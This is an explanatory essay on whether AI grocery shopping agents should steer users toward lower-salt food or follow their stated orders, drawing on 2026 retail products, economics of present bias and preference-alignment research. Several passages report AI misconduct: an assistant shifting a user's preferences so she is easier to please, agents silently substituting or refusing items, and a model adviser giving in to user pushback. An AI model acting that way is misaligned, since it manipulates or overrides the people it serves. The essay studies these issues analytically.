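# Should AI shopping agents steer users toward healthier choices or follow their stated preferences?

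## How AI shopping agents choose groceries and where they can steer

AI shopping agents are programs that select products for a user and can place the order. For groceries, they turn a request, such as a handwritten list, a photograph of a meal or the words "order my usuals", into a basket of specific brands and pack sizes from a specific shop. Several large grocers and delivery companies released such agents to their customers in 2026. The products an agent chooses among differ in salt, sugar and fat, so its choices affect how much of each the user eats.

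Companies use the word "agent" loosely. Strictly speaking, an assistant recommends recipes or products and leaves the buying to the user, while an agent can make the purchase, sometimes only with the user's permission. Much of the grocery software of late 2026 falls in between, since it assembles a whole basket but leaves the customer to pay. Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026) described one example, Cart Assistant, which turns shopping lists and recipe screenshots into baskets ready for checkout.

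A shopper might tell her agent in January, "help me eat less salt". This is a standing instruction, given once and meant to apply to many later purchases. In June she says "order the usual", which, judging by her past orders, includes salted crisps and ready meals. She may have forgotten the January instruction, changed her mind, or assumed that the agent was already limiting her salt. The agent can't reliably determine which.

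In September 2024 Ken Murphy, chief executive of the British supermarket chain Tesco, told a conference that its Clubcard loyalty scheme could detect when a shopper was buying 250 per cent of their recommended daily salt and suggest lower-sodium replacements, according to The Independent's *Tesco could use AI to encourage Clubcard shoppers to make healthier choices*. Tesco then said it was not looking at introducing such a nudge, as JOE's *Tesco planning to use AI to nudge shoppers to buy healthier food* (2024) reported. Grocery Gazette's *Tesco trials AI shopping assistant with 280,000 colleagues ahead of customer rollout* (2026) described a more modest tool that plans meals and helps fill baskets, using customers' dietary needs and shopping history.

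### The steps of a delegated purchase

The less specific a shopper's instruction, the more the agent decides what to buy. In April 2026, a technology director at Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, demonstrated its assistant, Olive, by asking for eggs, bread and a "couple of other things for dinner tonight". Olive added free-range eggs, white bread and a beef and vegetable soup to the cart and showed some alternative brands, according to iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff* (2026). The director hadn't specified white bread or soup.

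The software then checks its data about the customer. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, supplies its assistant with order history, saved preferences and what the assistant has learned from earlier conversations. In *From idea to your cart in seconds*, John Adams, the company's vice-president of product, gives the example of a household that usually cooks vegetarian food and gets vegetarian dinner ideas without asking. Such a profile can contain conflicts between stated preferences, which are what the shopper has said she wants ("less salt"), and revealed preferences, which the software infers from what she has bought (the crisps).

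Saved instructions can also become outdated. Staples, whose same-day delivery runs through Instacart, tells customers that a preference such as banana ripeness will carry over to future orders and that they will get a prompt to review it every 30 days. On that schedule, the shopper would have received about five prompts to review "less salt" before June.

Next the software finds products that match the request and are in stock at the chosen store, and ranks them. "Crisps" may match dozens of products when only one or two will go into the basket, so the ranking largely determines what the customer gets. A simple ranking scores each product on factors such as price and fit with past purchases, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If the designer includes a small weight for low salt, a reduced-salt packet can move from fourth place to first, and the customer sees only the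 resulting packet. Low salt would compete with other factors in that total. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, argues in the University of Sydney's *Do Woolworths shoppers want Google AI adding items to buy* (2026) that the products Olive highlights reflect promotions and commercial relationships.

The highest-ranked products go into the basket. iTnews reported that Woolworths runs eight checking programs, which it calls "judges", on Olive's answers before customers see them. One recalculates every price and quantity. Another checks whether Olive has met the customer's goal, and fails a $25 basket when the customer asked for dinner within $20. A similar program could catch a basket that exceeded a salt limit, but someone would first have to set that limit, because a request like "help me eat less salt" doesn't specify one.

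In the last step, the shopper reviews the order and pays. Gal doubts that this review restores much control. He argues that the system may already have shaped many of the substantive decisions by checkout, and that the shopper now approves selections she used to make herself.

### What the products of 2026 do without confirmation

On 22 July 2026, Schnucks, a grocer with 112 stores in Missouri, Illinois and Indiana, announced the most health-focused assistant. It developed the software with VitalityIP, a Boston technology company, and planned to release it in its app and on its website in late summer. Customers can enter allergies, dislikes and illnesses, including those of relatives, and the assistant can tailor its advice to people with diabetes or on GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Modern Retail's *Schnucks' new health-tracking AI assistant is a model for other retailers*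 (2026) reported that the assistant will not recommend products a customer can't or won't eat, and that it applies these restrictions in later conversations too. Customers can delete a condition from their profile if they no longer want related advice.

In its press release, reproduced in *Schnucks Pioneers Personalized Shopping Assistant* (Ohlemeier, 2026), Schnucks promises nutrition guidance, meal ideas and product recommendations, and does not mention payment. Tom Henry, the company's chief data and information officer, told Modern Retail that customers would at some point have an agent that shops for them. The product as announced is only an assistant, but it can strongly influence which foods a customer hears about.

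Instacart launched Clementine across the United States and Canada on 9 September 2026. According to Instacart's *Meet Clementine* (2026), customers can set preferences such as gluten-free, nut-free or vegetarian once, and Clementine applies them from then on. They can also say "order my usuals" to get a list drawn from past orders. The announcement doesn't specify which feature takes priority when the two conflict, as they do in the June order. Clementine's preference settings mostly cover diets and allergies, but Instacart's *Introducing Smart Shop* had already promised pages of products matched to customers' health goals, with high fibre and high protein among the first.

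Clementine presents a list, but the customer has to add it to the cart and pay, according to Engadget's *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine*. The article advises looking over the suggestions first, because orders placed this way tend to exceed Instacart's average basket of $115. Before the product had a name, Adams promised that it would not "finalize anything without explicit action". Shipt, a rival delivery service, launched its own assistant on the same day as Clementine and also lets customers review and edit the cart before checkout, Grocery Dive reported.

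Woolworths gave the new Olive to its staff in April 2026 and scheduled a July release for all customers who use its app for pick-up or delivery. Olive plans a week of meals and offers "smart swaps" to cheaper products, while a companion feature, Smart Baskets, predicts the items a customer buys every week. Woolworths Group's *Woolworths takes the hassle out of the weekly shop* (2026) quoted Amitabh Mall, the executive in charge, as wanting technology to remain "a helper and not a decider", with customers approving every item before checkout. Woolworths chose this limit. According to iTnews' *Woolworths to incorporate agentic AI into its Olive chatbot*, the Google software beneath Olive can add items and even handle checkout once a shopper consents, but Woolworths did not appear to plan on using those functions at first.

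Some shopping tools elsewhere do buy without a final confirmation. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported that Amazon's Auto-Buy completes an order when a product falls to a price the customer has set. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, whose examples are headphones and dumbbells, says the customer consents in advance by ticking a box and then has 24 hours to cancel before the product ships. That consent covers only one product at a set price. Google has been more cautious with a similar tool. Its *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* promises to buy only after the user has confirmed both the purchase and the shipping details. GB News' *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail* reported a similar promise about Gemini Spark, a general-purpose agent that links to Instacart and checks with the user before spending money.

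Hungryroot, an American food delivery service, comes closest to a weekly shop that the customer doesn't have to confirm. According to Hungryroot's *Grocery shopping gets personal*, its SmartCart uses AI to build a weekly cart from a customer's tastes and dietary needs, and the customer can "edit, approve, skip, or cancel" it. Hungryroot's *Can I cancel or edit a delivery after my shopping window closed* adds that customers can't change or cancel the order after the shopping window closes. So a customer who does nothing seems to receive what the software picked. If the June shopper used a service like that, the agent's decision about the crisps would stand unless she stepped in before the window closed.

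### Where health can enter, and which acts are nudges

Choice architecture is the way someone selects, orders and presents options to a chooser. The layout of a supermarket shelf is one example, and the ranking of a list of crisps is another. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing their cost much. Steering is broader, and here means anything an agent does that makes a healthier purchase more likely. An agent trying to reduce the salt in the June basket could act at six points.

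| Act | Step | What happens to the June order | Is it a nudge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Candidates | Crisps above a salt limit never come up | Only if she can see the filter and lift it |
| Ranking | Ranking | A reduced-salt packet comes first, her usual brand lower down | Yes |
| Offered swap | Basket or review | Her usual crisps go in, with a lower-salt packet on offer beside them | Yes, a mild one |
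| Prefilled basket | Basket | Lower-salt versions are already in, visibly marked, and she can change them back | Yes, if changing back is easy |
| Silent substitution | Basket, or after payment | Lower-salt crisps replace her usual ones without notice | No |
| Refusal | Any step before payment | The agent declines to order the crisps | No |

Ranking is the clearest example of a nudge, because every product stays available at the same price and only its position changes. A prefilled basket sets a default, which is what the agent buys if the user does nothing. Its effect depends on how many people leave defaults alone, and it remains a nudge as long as the user can override the agent's choice in a tap or two. The same default has much more influence over what arrives if the service ships untouched baskets automatically.

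Filtering is harder to classify because it can either follow a customer's instructions or steer her. If a customer with a nut allergy asks never to see nuts, an agent that hides them is not steering her. But if she asks for "less salt" and the agent decides on its own to hide every salted snack, it removes options that the store still stocks, and she won't know about them because she sees only what the agent shows her.

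A silent substitution leaves every option open only if the shopper notices it. She had already chosen her crisps, and she must spot the new packet at review before she can change it back. A difference of a few tenths of a gram of salt would be easy to miss, since people overlook much larger changes. Landymore (2026) recounted in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs in November 2026 because his AI agent had put four cartons of 18 in his cart. Eggs were not on his list, but he checked out the cart himself.

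Substitution is accepted in grocery delivery when a product is out of stock. Staples explains that customers can choose a "best match", picked by the person filling the order, name a specific replacement, or ask for a refund. In these cases the customer has agreed to the practice beforehand, and the product she wanted is unavailable. Neither justification applies to swapping crisps that are in stock, unless what she said in January counts as agreement.

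Paternalism means influencing or replacing a person's choice for their own good, based on someone else's judgement. Many nudges are not paternalistic. A retailer that ranks a brand first because the brand paid for the position is serving itself, and when a customer asks Olive for cheaper swaps, the swaps serve a goal she has named. Refusing to sell crisps to someone who never mentioned salt would be paternalistic without being a nudge. In the running example, the same lower-salt swap could be either paternalism or obedience. If the customer's January instruction still stands in June, the agent is applying her own judgement that she should eat less salt. If she has dropped it, the agent is holding her to a view she no longer has.

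The competing answers to the June order differ mainly in how they treat that doubt. One is that the agent should buy the crisps and ready meals, because she asked for them and her diet is her own choice. Another is that it should fill the basket with lower-salt versions, which she can change back, because she stated a considered goal in January and was only following a habit in June. A third is that it should order the usual, offer the swaps alongside and wait for her reply. A fourth is that it should steer her toward less salt even if she had never mentioned it, because the harm to her future health is the same either way. The last is to settle the question in January, when the agent could have asked how far she wanted "less salt" to go and whether it covered the usual.

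## What users want: orders, habits and considered goals

The June order for the usual crisps and ready meals conflicts with the January instruction to buy lower-salt versions, so an agent can't fill the order simply by obeying its user.

The agent shouldn't always follow the latest instruction, or always follow standing ones. Under the first rule, "order the usual" would override the nut allergy she mentioned in January if her usual basket dated from before the diagnosis and included peanut butter. Under the second, she couldn't buy crisps for a party without first amending something she said five months ago. To choose sensibly, the agent needs some idea of what she was trying to achieve with each instruction.

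### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

A shopper's stated preferences (what she has said) and revealed preferences (what she has bought) are both imperfect guides to what she wants. People say things carelessly, or because they sound virtuous. Purchases depend on discounts, what the shop had in stock and who else lives in the house. If she bought crisps, for example, they may be for her son.

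Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after informed, unhurried thought. It isn't recorded anywhere, so the agent has to estimate it from her instructions and habits or ask her. Some writers doubt that such a preference always exists.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of how a person can want something and also want not to want it. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. In his best-known example, two addicts both crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict wishes the craving did not move him to act, while the willing addict is content that it does.

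An agent that saw only purchases could not tell the two men apart. Nor could it distinguish two shoppers who buy crisps every week, one happily and the other with regret. Purchases show which desire a shopper acted on, but they are little evidence of whether the shopper wanted to act on it. The January request, "Help me eat less salt", looks like a second-order desire, since the shopper is asking for help against a craving she expects to have. But a second-order desire can be as shallow as any other. She may have made the request after seeing an advertisement and forgotten it by the weekend.

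In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those that show in behaviour, which may rest on factual mistakes, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

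An agent would have more discretion under Harsanyi's account than under Frankfurt's. Frankfurt's second-order desires are ones a person actually has, so the agent can ask about them, whereas Harsanyi's true preferences are hypothetical and someone has to work out what they would be. A shopper who has never thought about salt has no second-order desire about it for the agent to serve, but an agent following Harsanyi might still conclude that she truly prefers less of it. If a shopper has made a factual mistake, such as wrongly thinking a ready meal is low in salt, the agent can tell her the figure and let her choose again.

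*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences more finely, into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. It places Frankfurt's higher-order preferences in the identity layer. On this view, the June shopper could want crisps tonight while also aiming to lower her blood pressure and thinking of herself as someone who doesn't fuss about food.

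### Present bias

A shopper can give contradictory orders without being confused or misinformed. Economists often explain such reversals by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, set out a standard version of the model, in which a person values a series of present and future experiences as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

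Here u₀ is the pleasure or pain of the present moment, and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of later periods. Ordinary discounting, δ, gives each experience a little less weight the later it comes. Present bias, β, reduces the weight of all later experiences by the same proportion. If β is 1, there is no present bias.

Suppose eating a bag of crisps gives a shopper 10 units of pleasure right away and does 16 units of harm to her health later. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1. If she orders well ahead, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so both are discounted. The crisps are worth 0.6 × (10 − 16) = −3.6 to her, and she refuses them. When the bag is in front of her, only the harm is discounted, so the crisps are worth 10 − 0.6 × 16 = 0.4 and she eats them. Her tastes and her knowledge of the harm are the same both times.

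Suppose an agent sees only the second choice and assumes that β is 1. It infers that the later cost must be below 10, because otherwise she wouldn't take the crisps. It therefore concludes that each bag leaves her better off, and keeps buying them. But by her own figures, with no extra weight on the present, each bag leaves her worse off by 6.

From the same purchase, an agent that knew β was 0.6 could infer only that the cost was below 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 16.7. It would need her earlier refusal to infer that the cost was above 10. When the cost is between those two figures, she refuses the snack in advance but gives in later. She would accept a snack with a cost of 5 both times, so an agent would have no reason to second-guess her.

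The arithmetic explains the reversal but doesn't settle which choice deserves respect. Counting pleasure and harm at full weight, as in the figure of −6, assumes that the shopper's judgment is right when she plans ahead. Economists commonly make that assumption. They call the neglected harm to her later self an internality, and one argument for steering is based on it.

### Food chosen ahead and food chosen on the day

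Read and van Leeuwen tested the model on 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack, to be delivered in a week, and asked them to choose from apples, bananas, crisps, a Dutch nut snack and two kinds of chocolate bar. A week later they brought all the snacks and let people choose again.

About half the employees chose an unhealthy snack in advance, and about 83 per cent did on the day, based on the reported switching rates. Of the 99 who had planned to have fruit, roughly 70 switched to chocolate, crisps or nuts, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

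The procedure made it easy to switch snacks. Many people felt they should take the snack they had first chosen, and the researchers told them they could have anything and pretended to have no record of the earlier choice. A shopping agent does have that record, and a shopper who knows this may feel more bound by the earlier choice.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the advance choices. Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, approaching some just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. Among those due to receive the snack after lunch, 26 per cent chose an unhealthy one if asked after lunch, compared with 44 per cent if asked late in the afternoon. So an instruction given in advance isn't necessarily the result of calm reflection, and "less salt" might be partly due to the big dinner she had just eaten.

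Unlike with free snacks, people pay for groceries and usually order them before they eat. *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010) used an online grocer's records to compare orders that the same customers placed at different lead times. When delivery was further off, customers spent less and filled more of the basket with things they felt they should eat, such as vegetables, and less of it with things like ice cream. Next-day orders did not fit this pattern. The researchers did not assign the lead times, so part of the difference could come from the occasion. For example, people may order at short notice when they have guests.

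Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) came closer to a controlled test of grocery delivery in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*. They recruited 389 customers of two grocery shops in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Each customer chose $10 worth of food for delivery a week later from a list of 20 items, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. The person who delivered the food then surprised them with extra items and let them make up to four exchanges. The customers did not know they were in an experiment.

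At that delivery, 46 per cent exchanged at least one item. The revised baskets held significantly less fruit and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. In Chicago, the produce was perishable and the snacks were not, so bruised fruit might have explained the exchanges. The Los Angeles study therefore used mostly perishable foods of both kinds, and the same pattern appeared.

The reversals were fairly small. More than half the customers changed nothing, and only one of the 389 used all four exchanges. An agent that assumed every shopper had conflicting preferences would be wrong about most of these customers. When the researchers later offered to remove the option to exchange, about half the customers accepted, though those who had made exchanges were less likely to.

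Sadoff and colleagues then asked whether customers who made exchanges had ended up worse off. They estimated how much customers valued the characteristics of different foods, first from the advance choices, then from the choices at the door, and finally from only the foods that a customer had consistently chosen or rejected. The typical customer who made exchanges lost about 5 per cent of the basket's worth by the advance values, but gained about as much by the values at the door. By the third measure, half of these customers were worse off for having changed their minds. An agent that always upheld the earlier choice would have overruled many people whose exchanges did them no clear harm.

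These studies fit the June shopper less well than they seem to, because present bias is about eating now and a basket that arrives on Saturday is a choice for later. If she orders several days ahead, the model predicts fewer crisps. Temptation better explains an order for one-hour delivery on a Friday night. For a weekly shop, "the usual" may have more to do with habit, since she can repeat an old basket without checking what is in it. Or she may like crisps and have decided that they are worth the extra salt.

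### Inferring wants from purchases

An agent could avoid some of these puzzles by relying on what its user says, but people are not very good at describing what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. One copy of the agent saw only the person's choices and another saw only the instructions. The copy that saw the choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of people's own later choices, compared with 71 per cent for the copy that saw the instructions and 65 per cent for an agent with no information about the person.

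The participants could not reliably tell which method served them better. When they had to choose one of the two agents to act for them, 56 per cent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance.

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both written instructions and past choices, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Both companies have since released newer models, but the gap suggests that how an agent treats a request for "less salt" could depend on which company's model the grocer uses.

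The experiment doesn't show whether a grocer should favour shoppers' past choices over their instructions, because it scored the agents on how well they predicted people's later choices. That is a fair test for lotteries, but the food people later choose may not be what they want. An agent that perfectly predicted which doughnuts a dieter would buy would score 100 per cent, even if the dieter wanted to avoid them. Ellis and Huang mention present bias as a case where a person's true preferences may be unclear.

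*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces that problem with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato crisps. The host could assume the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. A host who refilled a bowl of salad would be much less likely to misjudge what the guest wants.

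Their model is about people scrolling through posts and videos, though it is easier to follow with the crisps. After each crisp, there is a probability q that the guest, on reflection, still wants another. There is also a probability p that she reaches for the next one on impulse, whether or not she wants it. The authors call p the "moreishness" of the food. Each crisp she still wants is worth v on average, and each one she eats costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The number she can expect to eat is

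1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the net value she can expect from the evening is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the crisps she wanted, and the part with p covers those she ate after she'd had enough. With v = 3 and W = 1, three guests might compare as follows.

| Guest | q | p | Expected crisps eaten | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small appetite, no impulse | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
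| Small appetite, strong impulse | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Large appetite, no impulse | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The last two guests both eat five crisps on average, so a host who counts crisps can't tell them apart, even with more data of the same kind. Yet one of them gets ten times as much out of the evening as the other. The model also accounts for people who consume heavily and then abruptly quit. If p rose above 0.8 for the guest with the small appetite, the evening would have negative value for her and she would stay at home.

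Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people what they want. If the guest with the strong impulse ate five crisps but says she had wanted two, the three extra imply a p of 0.75. A grocery agent could occasionally ask how many bags of crisps a week its user would like to buy, and compare the answer with her orders. Surveys yield far less data than behaviour does, so the researchers would use them mainly to find out where behaviour is a good guide to what people want. An agent might then reorder spinach readily but be slower to assume that the user wants more crisps.

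They also warn against treating every tempting product as a mistake. Foods that appeal to impulse often appeal on reflection too, and up to a point a more tempting product can leave a person better off.

An agent can also account for the conflict in how it interprets behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that best explain a person's actions, usually assuming that the person has one stable set of goals and plans well. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) instead models a person as having a quick, impulsive system and a slower, deliberate one.

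In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The impulsive system scores the doughnut 1 and the kale 0, while the deliberate system scores them −1 and 1. The deliberate system makes the decision, but overriding the impulse takes effort, which subtracts ψ from the kale's score. The kale then scores 1 − ψ and the doughnut −1, so the dieter drinks the kale only if ψ is 2 or less. If the snack is for tomorrow, the impulse is weaker and easier to resist. With the discount rates Peysakhovich uses later in the paper, the limit rises from 2 to 3.3. A dieter whose ψ is 3 would eat the doughnut today but order kale for tomorrow.

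Peysakhovich then simulated such dieters walking around a grid that contained one doughnut and one kale smoothie. Those who started next to the doughnut ate it. Others took a detour to avoid it on their way to the kale. Applied to thousands of these steps, the standard method inferred that the dieters liked doughnuts, since it had no other way to explain why anyone ate one. The two-system method correctly inferred that only the impulsive system liked them. The equivalent in a shopping app might be a customer who buys crisps whenever they appear on her screen but has turned off snack recommendations.

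The correction worked on simulated dieters whose discount rates were supplied to the program. But when the dieters' impulsive systems anticipated later restraint by their deliberate systems and the program assumed that they didn't, the program went wrong in the same way as the standard method.

Both models assume that the deliberate side is the real person. An agent that does the same can attribute any purchase it rates as a poor choice to impulse. It needs some independent sign of conflict, such as a detour, a complaint or a January instruction, before it discounts what someone buys. A single purchase is also weak evidence of what someone values. In the model of *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), intuitive choices are partly random, and the options that look most attractive need not be the ones a person values most on reflection.

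### When preferences change over time

The shopper may have changed her mind since January, rather than had trouble acting on goals she still holds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

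"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" represents a person's preferences at a given time as a reward function, which scores what the AI does. This function can change, partly because of the AI's own actions. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person might come to have. It compares eight ways of choosing which preferences to serve and finds a flaw in each.

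An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can hold her to views she would otherwise have outgrown. If it is instead rewarded for her total satisfaction, judged at each moment by the preferences she has then, it can gain by making her easier to satisfy. In one version of the story, Alice's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. It supports her fast-food habit and she ends up truly content, although this outcome would have horrified her when she first instructed it. The more cautious rules avoid this, but in many situations they allow the AI only to do nothing.

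Kanwal and Tran propose judging an AI system partly by how people look back on what it did. Their condition, reflective endorsement, requires a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, including how her preferences changed, to stay below a set tolerance. Her dissatisfaction is measured by her preferences at the end of the period, and is high if she would then prefer some other course of events that was readily available.

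For the June shopper, the period might end in December. D is high if she looks back over a year of crisps and wishes the agent had bought the reduced-salt ones that were in stock. It is also high if the agent swapped her crisps every week and she resented it. The test can therefore count against either obeying or steering, depending on how she feels in December. But the agent has to act in June, when it can only guess at her later view. Kanwal and Tran do not say how to measure D.

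Alice's assistant would pass this test because she is content at the end. Kanwal and Tran deal with such cases through separate conditions, one of which limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences from how they would have developed under a baseline such as minimal intervention. Someone still has to choose that baseline, and the past behaviour of a grocery app that has always promoted crisps would be an odd choice.

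### Long-term goals against immediate preferences

Language models also face this conflict in conversation, where users can argue with them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 test scenarios in areas such as health and finance, written with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each one, a person has a sincere long-term goal and an immediate preference that gets in its way.

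Kelley and Riedl ran the scenarios as ten-round conversations. One copy of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight Chinese model, played an adviser whose job was to help the person reach the goal. Another copy played the person, who kept pushing back, downplaying the difficulties and asking for an easier way. After each round, a third model judged whether the adviser was still serving the goal or had started to accommodate the preference.

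The adviser gave in more often as the rounds went on. Telling it about the person's age, job and personality made no significant difference. But when the person drew on those details to argue from personal experience, the odds that the adviser gave in were between four and five times as high as under generic pushback. A shopper who says "I've had a rotten week and crisps are the one thing I look forward to" may therefore be more likely to sway an agent than one who only repeats her order.

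In this result, one model played both the adviser and the person being advised, and another model was the judge. The set-up may have encouraged the adviser to give in, because its instructions told it to consider the person's immediate concerns as well as their goals and explained why an agreeable answer would be tempting.

The scenarios also specify which of the two wants is the person's real goal, so any move towards the other counts as a failure. A grocery agent doesn't have that information. If the shopper argues for her crisps for ten rounds, she may be rationalising a craving, or she may be telling the agent that it misunderstood what she meant in January.

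## Arguments for steering toward healthier food

An agent still has to choose products when it can't tell whether its user is giving in to a craving or correcting a misunderstanding. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a general reason to lean toward the healthier ones. Libertarian paternalism is their term for steering people toward choices that will make them better off while leaving them free to choose otherwise, for example by putting the fruit before the desserts in a cafeteria. Other arguments rest on the harms people overlook and on their own later judgement, and one would allow an agent to refuse an order outright.

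### No neutral ranking

Thaler and Sunstein imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people take. She has to put them in some order, and she could pick the one she thinks will make her customers best off, pick one at random, or pick the one that will make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein accept that the first option is paternalistic, but ask whether anyone would recommend the other two.

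Applied to a shopping agent, the argument would be that the agent must rank some packet of crisps first, and that shoppers will buy more of whichever packet that is. Since the agent will influence shoppers in any case, it should influence them for the better by putting the healthier, reduced-salt packet first.

There is good evidence that the way options are presented affects what people choose. Thaler and Sunstein cite research on American retirement plans in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent once employers signed up everyone who didn't opt out. A shopping agent probably has more influence than a cafeteria director, because diners see all the dishes, while a shopper may see only the product in her basket. Asking her to choose isn't neutral either. When employers required people to choose, more enrolled than under opt-in and fewer than under automatic enrolment. Thaler and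 Sunstein add that many employees would rather not have to choose at all, and a shopper who says "order the usual" presumably feels the same way.

A shopping agent has an option that is missing from the cafeteria director's three, which is to try to buy what the shopper would have picked herself. It can do this because it serves one person who has told it something about what she wants, while the director serves hundreds who have told her nothing. Buying this way affects what the shopper gets without relying on anyone else's view of what is good for her. Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of making people better off. But when they conclude that paternalism is often unavoidable, they use the much broader description "effects on individual choices". An agent can't avoid affecting the shopper's choices, but it can avoid selecting food with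 the goal of making her better off.

Following stated preferences gives an agent little guidance when a request is vague. Woolworths' assistant could not have followed the customer's preference when asked for a "couple of other things for dinner", because the customer probably had no particular soup in mind. Even a firm habit may have begun by accident, perhaps because a shop once displayed those crisps at eye level. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) centres on this point, arguing that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so starting points will shape their choices whatever a planner does. The argument is therefore fairly strong for open-ended requests but weak for specific ones like "the usual".

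For vague requests, Thaler and Sunstein suggest three ways to choose a starting point when a planner can't measure welfare directly. The planner can copy what most people would pick if they had to choose, make each person choose, or use the default that the fewest people reverse. An agent could easily apply the last of these by counting how many shoppers switch from the reduced-salt crisps back to regular ones. But a low count would mean little if most shoppers hadn't noticed the change.

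Thaler and Sunstein also consider going beyond what is unavoidable, such as by moving a cafeteria's desserts to another spot so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. A shopping app could similarly put crisps behind an extra screen. This slightly inconveniences people who simply like dessert, but helps those who would eat it if it were in front of them and can resist when it is harder to get. To justify the extra step, one has to show that a fair number of people are in the second group.

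### The costs a shopper neglects

Economists identify that group by the part of the future cost that people leave out when they choose. For the shopper and her bag of crisps in the earlier example, with a β of 0.6 and 16 units of later harm, this internality is

(1 − β) × delayed cost = 0.4 × 16 = 6.4

This is the difference between the bag's apparent worth when she is about to eat it (0.4) and its worth with the harm fully counted (−6). The welfare argument for steering is that people neglect such harm and so buy things that make them worse off, and that an agent could prevent some of those purchases with little downside for them.

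Steering helps the shopper only when the cost she neglects is larger than the gain she expects from the purchase. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) argue in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* that a person may rationally accept the health risk of sugary drinks because she enjoys them more than she minds the harm. They therefore advise governments to correct for neglected costs instead of trying to minimise consumption.

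Allcott and colleagues combined records of American households' purchases with a large survey that tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They predicted that the average household would buy roughly a third less of these drinks if its members knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and had perfect self-control. They separately estimated that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by about 1.4 per cent. At that rate, the price would have to rise by about a quarter to cut purchases by a third, so people buy these drinks as if they cost about a quarter less than they do.

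The estimate comes from comparing different households, and people who know more about nutrition may also like sweet drinks less. The researchers adjusted for the tastes people reported, but such adjustments are never complete. The average also describes few shoppers well. Someone at the 90th percentile of consumption drinks 6.5 times as much as the median person.

An agent might handle these differences better than a tax, which charges everyone the same. Allcott and colleagues recommend aiming policy at the people who neglect the largest costs, and an agent with years of order history is more likely than a tax collector to find them. It could then subtract a shopper's own 6.4 from the crisps' score when ranking snacks. Swaps can also improve health. In randomised trials that Allcott and colleagues cite, children and adolescents who had diet drinks in place of sugary ones for 12 to 18 months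 ended up 2 to 4 pounds lighter.

However, the deduction depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. If the shopper gets 18 units of pleasure from a bag of crisps, rather than the 10 the agent assumes, each bag leaves her 2 units better off and the agent would be wrong to withhold it. A tax would still let her weigh the higher price against her own pleasure, whereas an agent that drops the crisps from the basket makes that decision for her.

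Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about whether policymakers should respect people's long-run or short-run preferences, and therefore about which choices count as mistakes. The argument from present bias is also weaker for a weekly shop than for a Friday-night delivery, because the bias has less effect on food ordered days ahead.

### Agents trained on short-term approval

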